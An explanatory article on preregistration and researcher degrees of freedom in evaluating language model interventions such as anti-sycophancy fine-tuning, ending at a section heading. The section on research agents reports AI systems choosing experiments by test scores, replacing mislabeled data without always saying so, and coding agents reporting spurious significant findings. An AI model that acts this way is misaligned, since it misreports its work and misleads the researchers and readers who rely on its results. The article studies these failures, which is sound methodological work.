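# Pre-registration and candid reporting of limitations in evaluations of language model interventions

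## What is a language model intervention, and what does it mean to register its evaluation?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions and carry out written tasks. A language model intervention is a deliberate change whose effect someone wants to measure. The change may be to the model, its surroundings, or the work of people who get access to it. Preregistering an evaluation means making a time-stamped record of what the study will test and how, before anyone can know the results. Medicine and psychology have used preregistration for years, but language model researchers have taken it up only recently.

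A paper might claim that fine-tuning a model makes it flatter users less. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Researchers call the flattery sycophancy, which *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes as an excessive tendency to go along with what the user seems to prefer or believe. Before accepting the claim, a reader needs to know which model served as the comparison, which questions the researchers put to both models, what counted as flattery, and who or what did the counting. The reader also needs to know how many other versions of the training or the test the researchers tried before choosing the one in the paper, which is the information most likely to be missing.

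The measured effect of an intervention can depend on which model is tested. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports that adjusting a small selection of neurons, the individual computing units of a model, weakened the preference for sycophantic answers on four sets of test questions in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The paper also tests a variant that selects what to tune differently. On several tests, the variant did better than the main method in the larger model and worse in the smaller one, so a paper on only one of the models could have recommended either method, depending on the model it used.

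### Three kinds of intervention

Fine-tuning is an intervention on the model itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues, who reduced a model's deference to users' opinions by fine-tuning it on synthetic data. Other interventions of this kind include steering, which adds a signal to the model's internal activity while it runs, and unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge.

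A researcher can also change a model's surroundings instead of the model itself. The simplest case is changing the prompt, the text that the model receives. *From Preference Data to Personalization* mentions a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on which prompts telling the model to adopt a third-person perspective reduced conformity in some settings. The harness is everything around a fixed model that affects its score. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) include prompts, limits on answer length, rules for retrying and the software that reads the answers.

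Interventions on people's work give people access to a model, and their evaluations measure what those people then produce. For example, a researcher might assign half the trainee lawyers in a group to draft contracts with a model and half without one, and have examiners mark the contracts blind. Such a study looks much like a clinical trial. Participants differ from one another, learn as they go and sometimes drop out, and each additional one costs money.

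### The parts of an evaluation

Whatever the intervention, an evaluation has four parts, and a change in any of them can change the result.

- The comparison condition supplies the baseline, usually the same model without the intervention. Xu and Chen report that an automatic search for better prompts raised the score of Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, by 34 percentage points on a set of questions about ageing and health. The improved versions scored 54.0% and 54.5%. A fixed answer, given without reading the question, scored 53.9%.
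- The test items are the questions or tasks. Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a particular wrong option.
- The outcome measure is the number that the researchers compute from the responses. Shapira and colleagues counted how often the model moved to the wrong option. Measures with similar names may count different things: *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a benchmark, SycEval, that separates cases where giving way to the user leads to a correct answer from cases where it leads to a wrong one.
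- The scorer turns each response into a mark. It may be a person, a second language model or a few lines of code that look for an option letter. Xu and Chen's scorer marks an answer as wrong if it cannot read one, so a model can gain points by formatting its answers better.

If a study has several outcome measures, the researchers should name one in advance as the primary outcome and judge the main claim by it. A specification is one complete set of choices about the model, prompt, settings, scoring rule and analysis. In most studies, researchers could defend a great many specifications, which is the main reason to register one.

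### Registering the plan

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, describe the procedure. Before starting, the researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. They then follow the plan as closely as they can. If something unforeseen forces a change, they may make it, provided that the final paper states the change and the reason for it. Researchers can keep the plan private until the study is over.

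Some language model researchers add a technical safeguard, as Xu and Chen did by publishing a hash of each plan, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. They registered their fourth study on the Open Science Framework at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026 and locked the plan in their own code repository four minutes later. A time stamp proves only that the plan existed at that time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that it cannot stop a dishonest researcher from registering a study that has already run, or from registering several plans and publishing one.

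A registered report goes further by adding peer review before there are any results. The researchers submit the plan to a journal, the reviewers may ask for changes, and the journal then accepts the paper in principle. If the researchers carry out the plan, the journal publishes the paper whatever the outcome. This removes the journal's incentive to prefer positive findings and lets reviewers correct a faulty design before the study is run. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in language research that offered it.

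The plan is one document with one date. A design record is kept throughout the study, with dated entries for the plan, pilots, settings, decisions, failures and changes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of models shrunk to use fewer computing resources, reprints its four frozen protocols in full, with dated amendments. Its author also used language models to extract claims from earlier papers, and admits that nobody logged the model names, prompts and settings at the time. Outsiders can therefore check the protocols and the extracted claims, but cannot rerun the extraction.

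### Confirmatory and exploratory analysis

Registration separates confirmatory analyses, which researchers fix before they see the results, from exploratory analyses, which they choose afterward. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) describe this as the difference between prediction and postdiction, and argue that hindsight bias makes it hard for researchers to keep the two apart on their own.

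By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if data at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when the intervention does nothing. Suppose a researcher tries fifteen wordings of an anti-flattery prompt, none of which has any effect, and reports the best. If the fifteen tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. (Tests of similar prompts on the same questions are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, though still above 5%.) If the researcher instead registers the best wording and tests it once on new questions, the chance of a significant result is 5%.

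Trying many versions and reporting only the one that gave a significant result, as if it were a single planned test, is p-hacking. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, uses the same number of prompt variants, fifteen, as an example of legitimate development that researchers should still disclose. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* notes that researchers can p-hack without intending to, and that the risk of a false finding rises either way.

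A small difference can decide whether a test is labeled confirmatory or exploratory. When Xu and Chen chose new benchmarks for the confirmatory part of their third study, they required each to have at least 1,000 test questions. Autocast, a set of yes-or-no forecasting questions, had 977. They ran it anyway, but declared it exploratory before the first call to a model and gave it no verdict. Studies with the same label can also differ. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out that a researcher may state a hypothesis in advance without planning the analysis, and that people often treat stating the hypothesis and planning the analysis as the same thing.

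### Confounds, limitations, blockers and deviations

Four kinds of trouble come up in the reports of such studies, and they call for different responses.

A confound is a difference between the compared conditions, other than the intervention, that could explain the result. Xu and Chen tested whether cutting off a model's written reasoning would leave fewer answers unfinished. In one condition, the model had 512 tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning and answer together. In the other, the software ended the reasoning after 512 tokens and then allowed up to 1,500 more for the answer. Fewer answers were left unfinished in the second condition, but either the cut-off or the extra tokens could explain this, so Xu and Chen claim an effect only for the two changes combined.

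A limitation restricts what the results support, even if nothing went wrong. For example, Xu and Chen tested five models on eight benchmarks and state that their results do not extend beyond those models and benchmarks.

A blocker is anything that stops a planned part of a study from being done, or from being informative. For example, the plan for Xu and Chen's fourth study named a particular rented machine, but the host never freed a graphics card for it. Xu and Chen copied the disks to another machine and ran the study there.

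A deviation is a departure from the registered plan, whether or not the researchers disclose it. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the registered rule for reading the model's replies discarded valid answers on four questions. The researchers corrected the rule for their main analysis and reported the results under both versions, so a reader who distrusts the correction can use the original figures. The correction changed one of 18 test decisions by raising a correlation from 0.43, which failed the registered threshold, to 0.57, which passed.

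A confound that researchers cannot remove becomes a limitation on what they can claim, and a blocker often forces a deviation from the plan. Xu and Chen's blocker did not force a deviation, because their plan allowed one change of graphics card before a stated point in the study.

### How the practice reached language models

Registration began with clinical trials. Companies and researchers tended not to publish trials with disappointing results, so doctors who read the journals saw mostly favorable ones. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and from July 2005 the leading medical editors refused to consider unregistered trials. According to Vaccaro, the American registry now holds more than half a million entries.

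Psychology later adopted registration, among other reforms, after researchers repeated published studies and often failed to get the same results. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reported repetitions of 100 studies by a large group of researchers, the Open Science Collaboration. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but 36% of the repetitions, and the effects were on average half as large. A failed repetition does not prove that the original finding was false, since the repetition can miss a real effect. But a drop of that size is hard to attribute to chance, and many psychologists blamed flexible analysis and the selective reporting of results.

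In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed preregistration for language research. They searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned it, two of which had preregistered a study. They also drafted questions about hypotheses, measures, data and settings for researchers to answer in advance. Preregistration has spread quickly since then. In 2026, Vaccaro argued at a major machine learning conference that it should be standard in experiments on AI agents, and Xu and Chen list nine other papers from that year with preregistered or frozen designs. Far more language model papers still appear without any plan.

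### Reproducibility, credibility and validity

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing. A result is reproducible if rerunning the procedure gives the same number. It is credible, in the sense that matters for registration, if the researchers did not select it from many. It is valid if the number measures what the claim is about. (The psychology project of 2015 used "reproducibility" for repeating a study with new participants, which is a harder test than rerunning.)

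Researchers who call a language model result reproducible need to specify whether they mean the wording of the responses, the scores or the verdicts. Xu and Chen sent identical requests to one model on two types of graphics card. In the main runs, about 58% of the responses differed in wording, but no accuracy score changed by more than one percentage point, and the nine verdicts they rechecked all stayed the same.

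A result can be reproducible without being credible. Anyone with the code can rerun the best of fifteen prompts and get the published score, but the rerun will not reveal the other fourteen. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen had promised to log codes identifying every request before a certain stage, but did not. When they later accepted that this was a deviation, they reran the analysis and all 8,426 numbers were unchanged. Their own rules still required them to withdraw every verdict and call the results descriptive.

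A reproducible result can also be invalid. An earlier search prompted Xu and Chen's work. It had apparently improved a small model, and the gain held up on a second batch of questions. Audits then found that the software had been sending the correct answer along with each question, as if the model had already given it. Repeating the test could not expose the error because every repetition contained it.

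Validity is also the hardest part of the claim about flattery. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic by that measure, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a source described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although on half of those questions the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong. Within a single model, prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. A lower score may therefore mean that the model has become less willing to accept suggestions in general. Shapira and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which may have different effects. They also found no consistent sign that deference on facts shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work, which is closer to what most people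 mean by flattery.

A researcher can register a test of how a model responds to user suggestions, follow the plan exactly, and still not know whether the intervention made the model more discerning or just less likely to change its answers. To find out, the researcher would need a second set of items in which a reliable source corrects the model's mistakes. The researcher can include these items in the plan from the start.

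## How can one experiment on a language model support opposite conclusions?

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model to be less sycophantic, then asks the original and fine-tuned models the same 2,000 questions, each with a wrong suggestion from the user. The original model adopts the suggestion 600 times. The fine-tuned model adopts it 540 times and refuses to answer 400 of the questions. If the researcher counts refusals as not giving in, sycophancy falls from 30% to 27%. Excluding refusals leaves 1,600 questions for the fine-tuned model, so its rate is 34% and sycophancy has risen. Both differences are statistically significant on a standard comparison of two proportions. A researcher could defend either rule and report only the result it gives.

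Vaccaro's taxonomy lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom, including how to handle refusals. These are defensible choices that may each change the result. She wrote the taxonomy for experiments that treat models as participants in behavioral studies, but most of the entries apply equally to tests of interventions.

### The choices, in the order of an experiment

The researcher first picks a model and a version of it. This choice can decide the finding. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, the better of two tuning methods depended on the size of the model. A paper with results from GPT-4 may not mention that the researcher also tried Claude and Gemini. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a researcher who repeats a disappointing run a month later may get a better result from what looks like the same model.

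The researcher also makes choices about the scaffolding, which is part of the harness. These include whether the model has access to earlier trials, which tools it can use, and whether instructions go in the system message (which sets general rules) or in the user's message. Even the number of requests sent at once can matter. The paper will describe the setup that the researcher kept, usually in a sentence or two, but readers can't tell from that description whether the researcher tried one setup or ten.

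Researchers also choose the prompt's wording, the order of its parts and any worked examples. They usually revise the prompt after seeing how the model responds, so the pilot can be hard to separate from the experiment. Even when a paper prints its final prompt in full, the reader cannot tell how many drafts came before it. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares this kind of revision to p-hacking and warns that researchers inexperienced with language models may not realize how much small differences in phrasing matter.

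Decoding settings control how the model picks each word. A higher temperature makes the choice more random, and the seed is the number that starts the random sequence. A researcher can rerun the experiment with new seeds until the answers look stable. If the report gives the temperature and seed of one run, readers can try to repeat that run, but they can't know about the runs it leaves out.

A researcher can also drop test questions as ambiguous after seeing that the intervention did badly on them, or keep adding questions until the result is significant. Checking for significance after every hundred questions, for example, creates several opportunities for a false positive. The paper will state only the final number of questions.

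To turn the responses into data, the researcher has to decide how to treat refusals and answers in the wrong format, what counts as a valid answer, and when to retry. If the software asks again whenever an answer is unreadable, a condition that produces more unreadable answers gets more attempts. In the methods section, the researcher may write only that invalid responses were "handled automatically".

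Language model researchers face analysis choices familiar from psychology, such as which statistical test to use, which variables to adjust for and which outliers to remove. They can also choose among many measures, including accuracy, win rate against another model and marks on a rubric. They can average over all questions or give each task equal weight, and a large gain on a task with few questions raises the overall score much more under equal weighting.

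Finally, researchers decide what to report. They may leave out pilot studies, or models and prompts that did not work. They may also present a hypothesis they formed from the results as if it had come first, which psychologists call HARKing, for "hypothesizing after results are known". In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers are asked to give the history of pilot testing because readers cannot reconstruct it from the paper.

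### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro also ran a simulation to show how far these choices can move a result. Its subject was anchoring, the tendency of people to let a number they have just seen pull their next estimate toward it. Anchoring is among the most widely replicated findings on human judgment, and the question was whether language models do the same. She crossed six choices:

| Choice | Options |
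|---|---|
| Model | nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt | a human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Anchor distance | high, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | comparative, embedded or incidental |
| Question | five estimation questions |
| Outliers | include or exclude |

Multiplying the options gives 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. Vaccaro computed an anchoring index for each one. A value near zero means the anchor had no effect, and a positive value means the estimates moved toward it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, which is reverse anchoring, to above 1.

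A researcher could conclude that language models anchor much as people do, that they do not anchor at all, or that they anchor backward, depending on which part of this range the researcher reported. The researcher could even pick three models from different families that happened to agree and present the agreement as evidence that the finding is robust. Vaccaro calls this an illusion of robustness. A reader could not tell whether the researcher chose the three models in advance or selected them from nine after seeing the results.

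She describes the simulation as an illustration and makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real. The extremes of 2,430 results show what a determined search could find, and a typical study would probably get a less extreme result. Some of the variation may also be real, since a model could anchor on one question and not on another. A researcher who reported only the first question would then have found a real effect but described it too broadly. The outlier rule, however, doesn't affect what the models do, so any difference it makes comes from the analysis alone.

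### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Part of the problem is luck, as in the earlier example of fifteen useless prompts. In general, if an intervention does nothing, k independent tests at significance level α all give a nonsignificant result with probability (1 − α)^k. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^k.

If there is no real effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result in eleven tries at α = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. The chance exceeds 50% with 14 tries and 90% with 45. It is the same whether the researcher runs every test and picks the best or stops at the first significant result.

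Correlation between the tries lowers these figures. When eleven prompts are tested on the same questions, a sample that favors one prompt probably favors the others too. If the eleven tests always gave the same answer, the chance of a false positive would stay at 5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of (normally distributed) test statistics, the chance is about 30%, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is about 13%. Readers of a published paper usually know neither the number of tries nor the correlation, so they cannot correct the result.

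The formula also assumes that each test is sound and errs only by chance, but a researcher's choice can bias the measurement itself. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes two tasks built so that the effect was absent. In one, models judged whether people or AI had written a set of peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available, so any substantial share of "AI" verdicts had to be an error. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, with no diet or other intervention in between, and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The researchers tried eleven configurations on each task, varying the prompt, the decoding settings and whether the model saw one item at a time or ten.

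If a prompt makes a model label human-written reviews as AI-written, it will probably do the same with the next batch. Testing on new data tends to eliminate lucky results, but this kind of bias can persist as long as the model stays the same. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose preregistering the study for a model that does not exist yet.

### Low cost and many choices

Vaccaro argues that experiments on language models combine the many defensible choices of psychology with the low cost of benchmarking. Psychologists have to recruit and pay more people for each new experiment, which limits how many versions they can run. Traditional machine learning researchers can rerun a benchmark cheaply, but the test questions and the measure are usually fixed, so they have less to vary. With a language model, there may be thousands of defensible versions of an experiment, and each further run takes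 seconds and costs pennies.

Either high cost or a shortage of options is enough to keep k small, but in language model research only the researcher's restraint limits it.

Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code on a user's files, have made it even easier to run many versions of an analysis. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), the writer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the data from one of their own published studies. With very little specific advice, it was asked to reproduce the results and then vary the key decisions in the analysis, and it produced a set of alternative statistical models. The writer wanted to see how much the results depended on the analysis, and publishing all of the versions would make the study more informative, but a researcher could make a similar request and publish only the version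 with the most favorable results.

Publishing the code does not solve this, because it contains only the version the researcher kept. A skeptical reader could write new prompts and test other models, but Vaccaro doubts that many reviewers will do so, since they work to deadlines and would have to pay for the model calls. Even a reader who does this and finds the result fragile cannot tell whether the researcher searched for it or got it by luck on the first attempt.

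### Choices specific to interventions

Someone testing an intervention compares two conditions, so anything that favors one of them can create an effect. The easiest way to make an intervention look good is to compare it with a weak alternative. A steering method may clearly reduce sycophancy compared with the unmodified model, but a single sentence in the prompt might have done the same. Xu and Chen's improved prompts, for instance, looked far less impressive when compared with a fixed answer.

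The two conditions may also receive different amounts of work. Researchers often try many settings for a new method but run the baseline on its defaults, so part of the gain comes from the tuning. Unequal computing resources can also account for part of a gain. Vaccaro's taxonomy includes giving some conditions higher limits on tokens, turns or time. Xu and Chen could not separate the effect of their cut-off from that of the extra tokens for this reason. A paper may list every limit correctly without pointing out that the limits differ.

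Selecting the best version of a model by its score on the test questions is harder to spot. During fine-tuning, researchers save copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints. Suppose a researcher saves twenty checkpoints and tests each on the same 500 questions. The original model and every checkpoint would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, so training has achieved nothing. Chance alone moves each score by about 2.2 percentage points (one standard error). If the errors were independent, the best checkpoint would score about 64% on average, and the researcher would measure a gain of about four points over the original model, tested once. Checkpoints from one run tend to make similar mistakes, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the best score would still be too high on average.

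The same thing happens when a researcher tries a range of steering strengths and reports the best result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) compare this kind of selection to training on the test set. As with prompts, researchers can avoid this problem by testing the chosen strength on new questions. Readers can't tell from the sentence "we use a steering strength of 8" whether the researchers did this.

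### When a language model does the scoring

Much of the evidence on how often such choices change conclusions comes from social science, where researchers now use language models to label texts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from earlier studies with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. In one task, the models classified sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing.

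The researchers then wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, then with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a model-based conclusion as wrong if it disagreed with the human-based one about whether there was a significant difference, or about its direction.

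When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. When the human labels did show one, at least one combination missed it for 98.1% of hypotheses and reversed it for 68.3%. At least one combination also gave the correct conclusion for 99.2% of the first group and 96.2% of the second, so a researcher could have supported either answer for nearly every hypothesis with a model and prompt that looked reasonable. Restricting the search to the seven best models lowered the rates of false and missed differences only to 69.7% and 68.1%.

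These percentages describe what a dishonest researcher could achieve. For honest researchers who pick one reasonable combination, Baumann and colleagues estimate the risk of a wrong conclusion at about 31% with the best models and 50% with the smallest, compared with about 53% for random labels. The 31% is an average of the error rates when the human labels show a difference and when they don't. With GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, the test found a difference 26% of the time when the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, the test missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

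Even accurate labeling could leave a high risk of a wrong conclusion. On one task, some combinations scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy and still had a 50% risk, probably because a model can make more errors on one group of texts than on the other. The same could happen when evaluating an intervention. Suppose that 20% of answers are sycophantic both before and after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model flatters more subtly and the scorer misses a quarter of its sycophantic answers. With 1,000 answers in each condition, the scorer would label 97.5% of all the answers correctly, but sycophancy would appear to have fallen from 20% to 15%.

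The study probably overstates the risk of error for a well-planned experiment with a large effect. Errors were most common when results were close to the significance threshold, and about half of the hypotheses simply compared texts that contain a keyword, such as "economy", with texts that don't. The researchers also treated the human labels as correct, although a test based on them is itself an estimate. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Larger ones did better, but with diminishing returns. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reduced the risk for Meta's Llama by only five percentage points.

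### Research agents that select results

Some researchers now have an AI system run the whole experiment, and the system may select results without anyone asking it to. Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning studies and write the papers. They invented a task, classifying sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers during training.

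Their main test concerned how each system chooses which of its experiments to develop or report. For each of 20 projects, they took five candidate experiments and ranked them from best to worst by their training and validation scores, which a researcher may properly use for selection. In the control condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other condition, Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates both times. Each system made 200 choices per condition:

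| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, control | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores therefore influenced both systems' choices, and The AI Scientist v2's much more than Agent Laboratory's. The AI Scientist v2 also chose easier benchmarks when its instructions included the best previous scores. It then made 47% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the instructions left those scores out. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four benchmarks on the list, whichever they were.

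In another experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test items, which should have capped accuracy at about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data with a subset or with data of its own in five of 20 runs, and four of those runs reported accuracy of 97% or more. Its papers did not always mention the substitution. Neither system trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either chose its measure to make the results look better.

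Luo and colleagues used a language model as an auditor, and it could rarely spot such problems from the finished paper alone. It judged correctly 51% of the time, on a set where guessing would give 50%. When it also had the logs and code, it was correct 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

More recent agents are better at analysis, but they still select which results to report. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A single test chosen before seeing the data would produce one 5% of the time. Some agents corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not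 restore the 5% rate, because the data had already influenced which analyses they tried.

The request for a compelling finding probably explains part of these figures, and a neutral instruction might give lower ones. Researchers also disagree about how much human encouragement agents need to p-hack. Thomas and colleagues cite both Luo and colleagues and *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), by Asher and colleagues, for the claim that AI research systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. Gunsilius and colleagues cite Asher and colleagues for a narrower point, that the analysis an agent chooses is sensitive to the prompt. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) accompanies a software tool, Agentic Bootstrap, that checks an agent's finding by comparing it with those the agent produces when the prompt changes slightly.

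Gunsilius and colleagues found that the behavior varied between agents on real data. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

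They measured this by resetting each agent and rerunning it on many subsamples of the data, which nobody can do with a human researcher. The reruns can also be used to correct the p-value. Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of 0.03, and it chooses that analysis twice as often on subsamples where the analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower as it does overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false positives close to 5%. It works only if the researcher writes the prompt without reference to the data and never changes it. If the researcher rewrites the prompt after a disappointing result, rerunning the agent cannot measure that part of the selection.

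## What should a preregistration and a design record contain?

A plan should settle each choice that could change the result before the researcher sees anything that might influence that choice. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a stranger should be able to read the plan's description of eligible models and decide whether any newly released model qualifies. Every other part of the plan should be equally specific, so that two strangers who follow it would reach the same verdict from the same answers.

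Researchers can start from an existing template. The registration site AsPredicted has a form with eight short fields, which Thomas and colleagues adapted for language models. Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote 15 questions for engineering experiments in language research, and Vaccaro wrote a longer template for experiments on AI agents. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) has a two-part form for machine learning, with one part to complete before training and the other before testing. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) is the most extensive template and covers a whole evaluation in six phases, from its purpose to its final report.

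### The claim

The hypothesis should name the intervention, the comparison, the outcome and the direction of the expected change. A researcher who registers "fine-tuning affects sycophancy" can claim success whether sycophancy rises or falls.

The plan also has to state how large a difference counts as a finding. Thomas and colleagues registered fixed thresholds for their two tasks with no true effect. They counted a configuration as producing a false finding if the model labeled at least 3% of the old peer reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in calories for at least 53% of the pairs of food diaries. With 100 pairs, a conventional one-sided test would have required 59%, but they chose a lower threshold to catch shifts of about three percentage points. Some readers will find 53% too low, since a model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time, but they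 know that the researchers chose it before the confirmatory model came out.

Most of the templates don't require researchers to state what result would count against the claim. Van Miltenburg and colleagues do ask for this in their separate questions for reproduction studies, where researchers have to define an unsuccessful reproduction and a margin of error. Tests of interventions need the same field, because a nonsignificant result could mean that the intervention does nothing or that the study was too small. A plan can distinguish these by naming the smallest effect worth having. If the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) falls entirely below that effect, the result counts against the claim. If the interval includes both that effect and zero, the study is inconclusive.

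A preregistration should state how each success criterion will be measured, because no result can fail a criterion that has no measure. Carro and colleagues retrospectively filled in their template for a 2023 study by Casper and colleagues, who trained a system to write prompts that made GPT-3 produce false statements. In the reconstructed plan, the share of false statements had to rise from 30% to above 70%, and the prompts had to be diverse. The share reached 74%. Most of the prompts were about Republicans, Democrats, Russia or Barack Obama, but nobody had defined a measure of diversity, so Carro and colleagues could only record doubts about whether the prompts were diverse.

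### The models, prompts and budgets

Vaccaro asks researchers to report the model's exact identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, because "GPT-4" is not specific enough. For a model accessed through a provider's interface, she also asks for the interface version and the date of access. For a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that training adjusts), she asks for the hash of the weight file and any quantization (rounding the weights to save memory).

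A fine-tuned model has no hash until training ends, so a plan for fine-tuning needs two dated parts. The form by Hofman and colleagues suits this well, although they designed it for models that predict outcomes from data. In the first part, researchers define the problem, the data, the measures and the baselines. In the second, completed after training but before testing, they record the method, the random seeds, the training settings, the computing budget, whether they have had access to the test data, and any changes to their first answers.

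For a fine-tuning study, the preregistration should specify the training examples, the settings the researcher may try, the number of training steps and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. The design record should identify the exact weights that came out. For steering, the preregistration would specify the layer that receives the steering signal, the signal's strength and the examples used to compute the signal. For unlearning, the researcher would list what the model should lose and what it should keep.

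The training seed should have its own entry. It sets, among other things, the order in which the model receives its training examples, and two runs that differ only in the seed can produce models that behave differently. A single run therefore supports a claim about only one fine-tuned model, so a researcher who wants to recommend the training method should plan several runs and state how the analysis will combine them.

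Hofman and colleagues include a field for baselines, where the researcher can list the unmodified model and a simple alternative, such as a one-sentence instruction. To keep the comparison fair, the plan should also fix how many settings the researcher will try for each condition.

Vaccaro asks for the exact prompts, including system messages and worked examples. If the software looks up documents for the model, she also asks for the document collection and the ranking method. The plan should also include decoding settings and the limits on tokens, time and retries. These limits should be equal across conditions unless the difference is the intervention. Van Miltenburg and colleagues add questions about software and hardware.

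### The test items and the scoring

The plan should state the source and version of the test items and the rule for choosing among them. Thomas and colleagues used the first 100 reviews from 2020 in one dataset and the first 100 pairs in another. This rule prevents the researcher from dropping awkward items, though the first 100 may not represent the rest. The source matters because public test questions may have been in the model's original training data. In a fine-tuning study, the researcher should also check that no test item resembles an example in the new training data.

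The primary outcome is best stated as a formula. Thomas and colleagues ask for an exact quantity computed over valid outputs, with "valid" defined by a required format and a set of allowed labels. For example, the outcome could be the number of answers marked as agreeing divided by the number of valid answers. A researcher who writes only "we will measure sycophancy" leaves open whether refusals belong in the denominator. That choice alone reversed the result in the earlier example of 2,000 questions.

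Hofman and colleagues describe a case from social media research in which the result depended on how the outcome was defined. With the same data and the same model, researchers could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts, but could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. The accuracy was high because few posts reach ten reposts, so guessing "no" is nearly always right.

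If a language model judges the answers, Vaccaro asks for the judge's version, its full prompt and a procedure for handling disagreements and refusals by the judge. The researcher should also compare the judge's scores with human labels separately for each condition, in case the judge misses more sycophancy in one condition than in the other.

Vaccaro requires researchers to decide in advance whether to exclude refusals, retry them, replace them with an estimated value or treat them as a separate category. Thomas and colleagues registered a rule for invalid answers in general. They would repeat the request once with the same prompt and settings, then drop the item if the answer was still invalid. The retry probably fixed few malformed answers, because their default temperature was zero, at which a repeated request tends to get much the same answer. They discarded a model's results if more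 than half of its answers were invalid, which left Gemini 3 Pro Preview without a usable result on either task. Without this rule, they could have adjusted the prompts for that model until it produced results they liked.

Dropping items can still favor one condition if that condition produces more invalid answers. The plan should therefore set a limit on invalid answers for each condition and treat the study as inconclusive if any condition exceeds its limit.

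### The test, the sample size and the stopping rule

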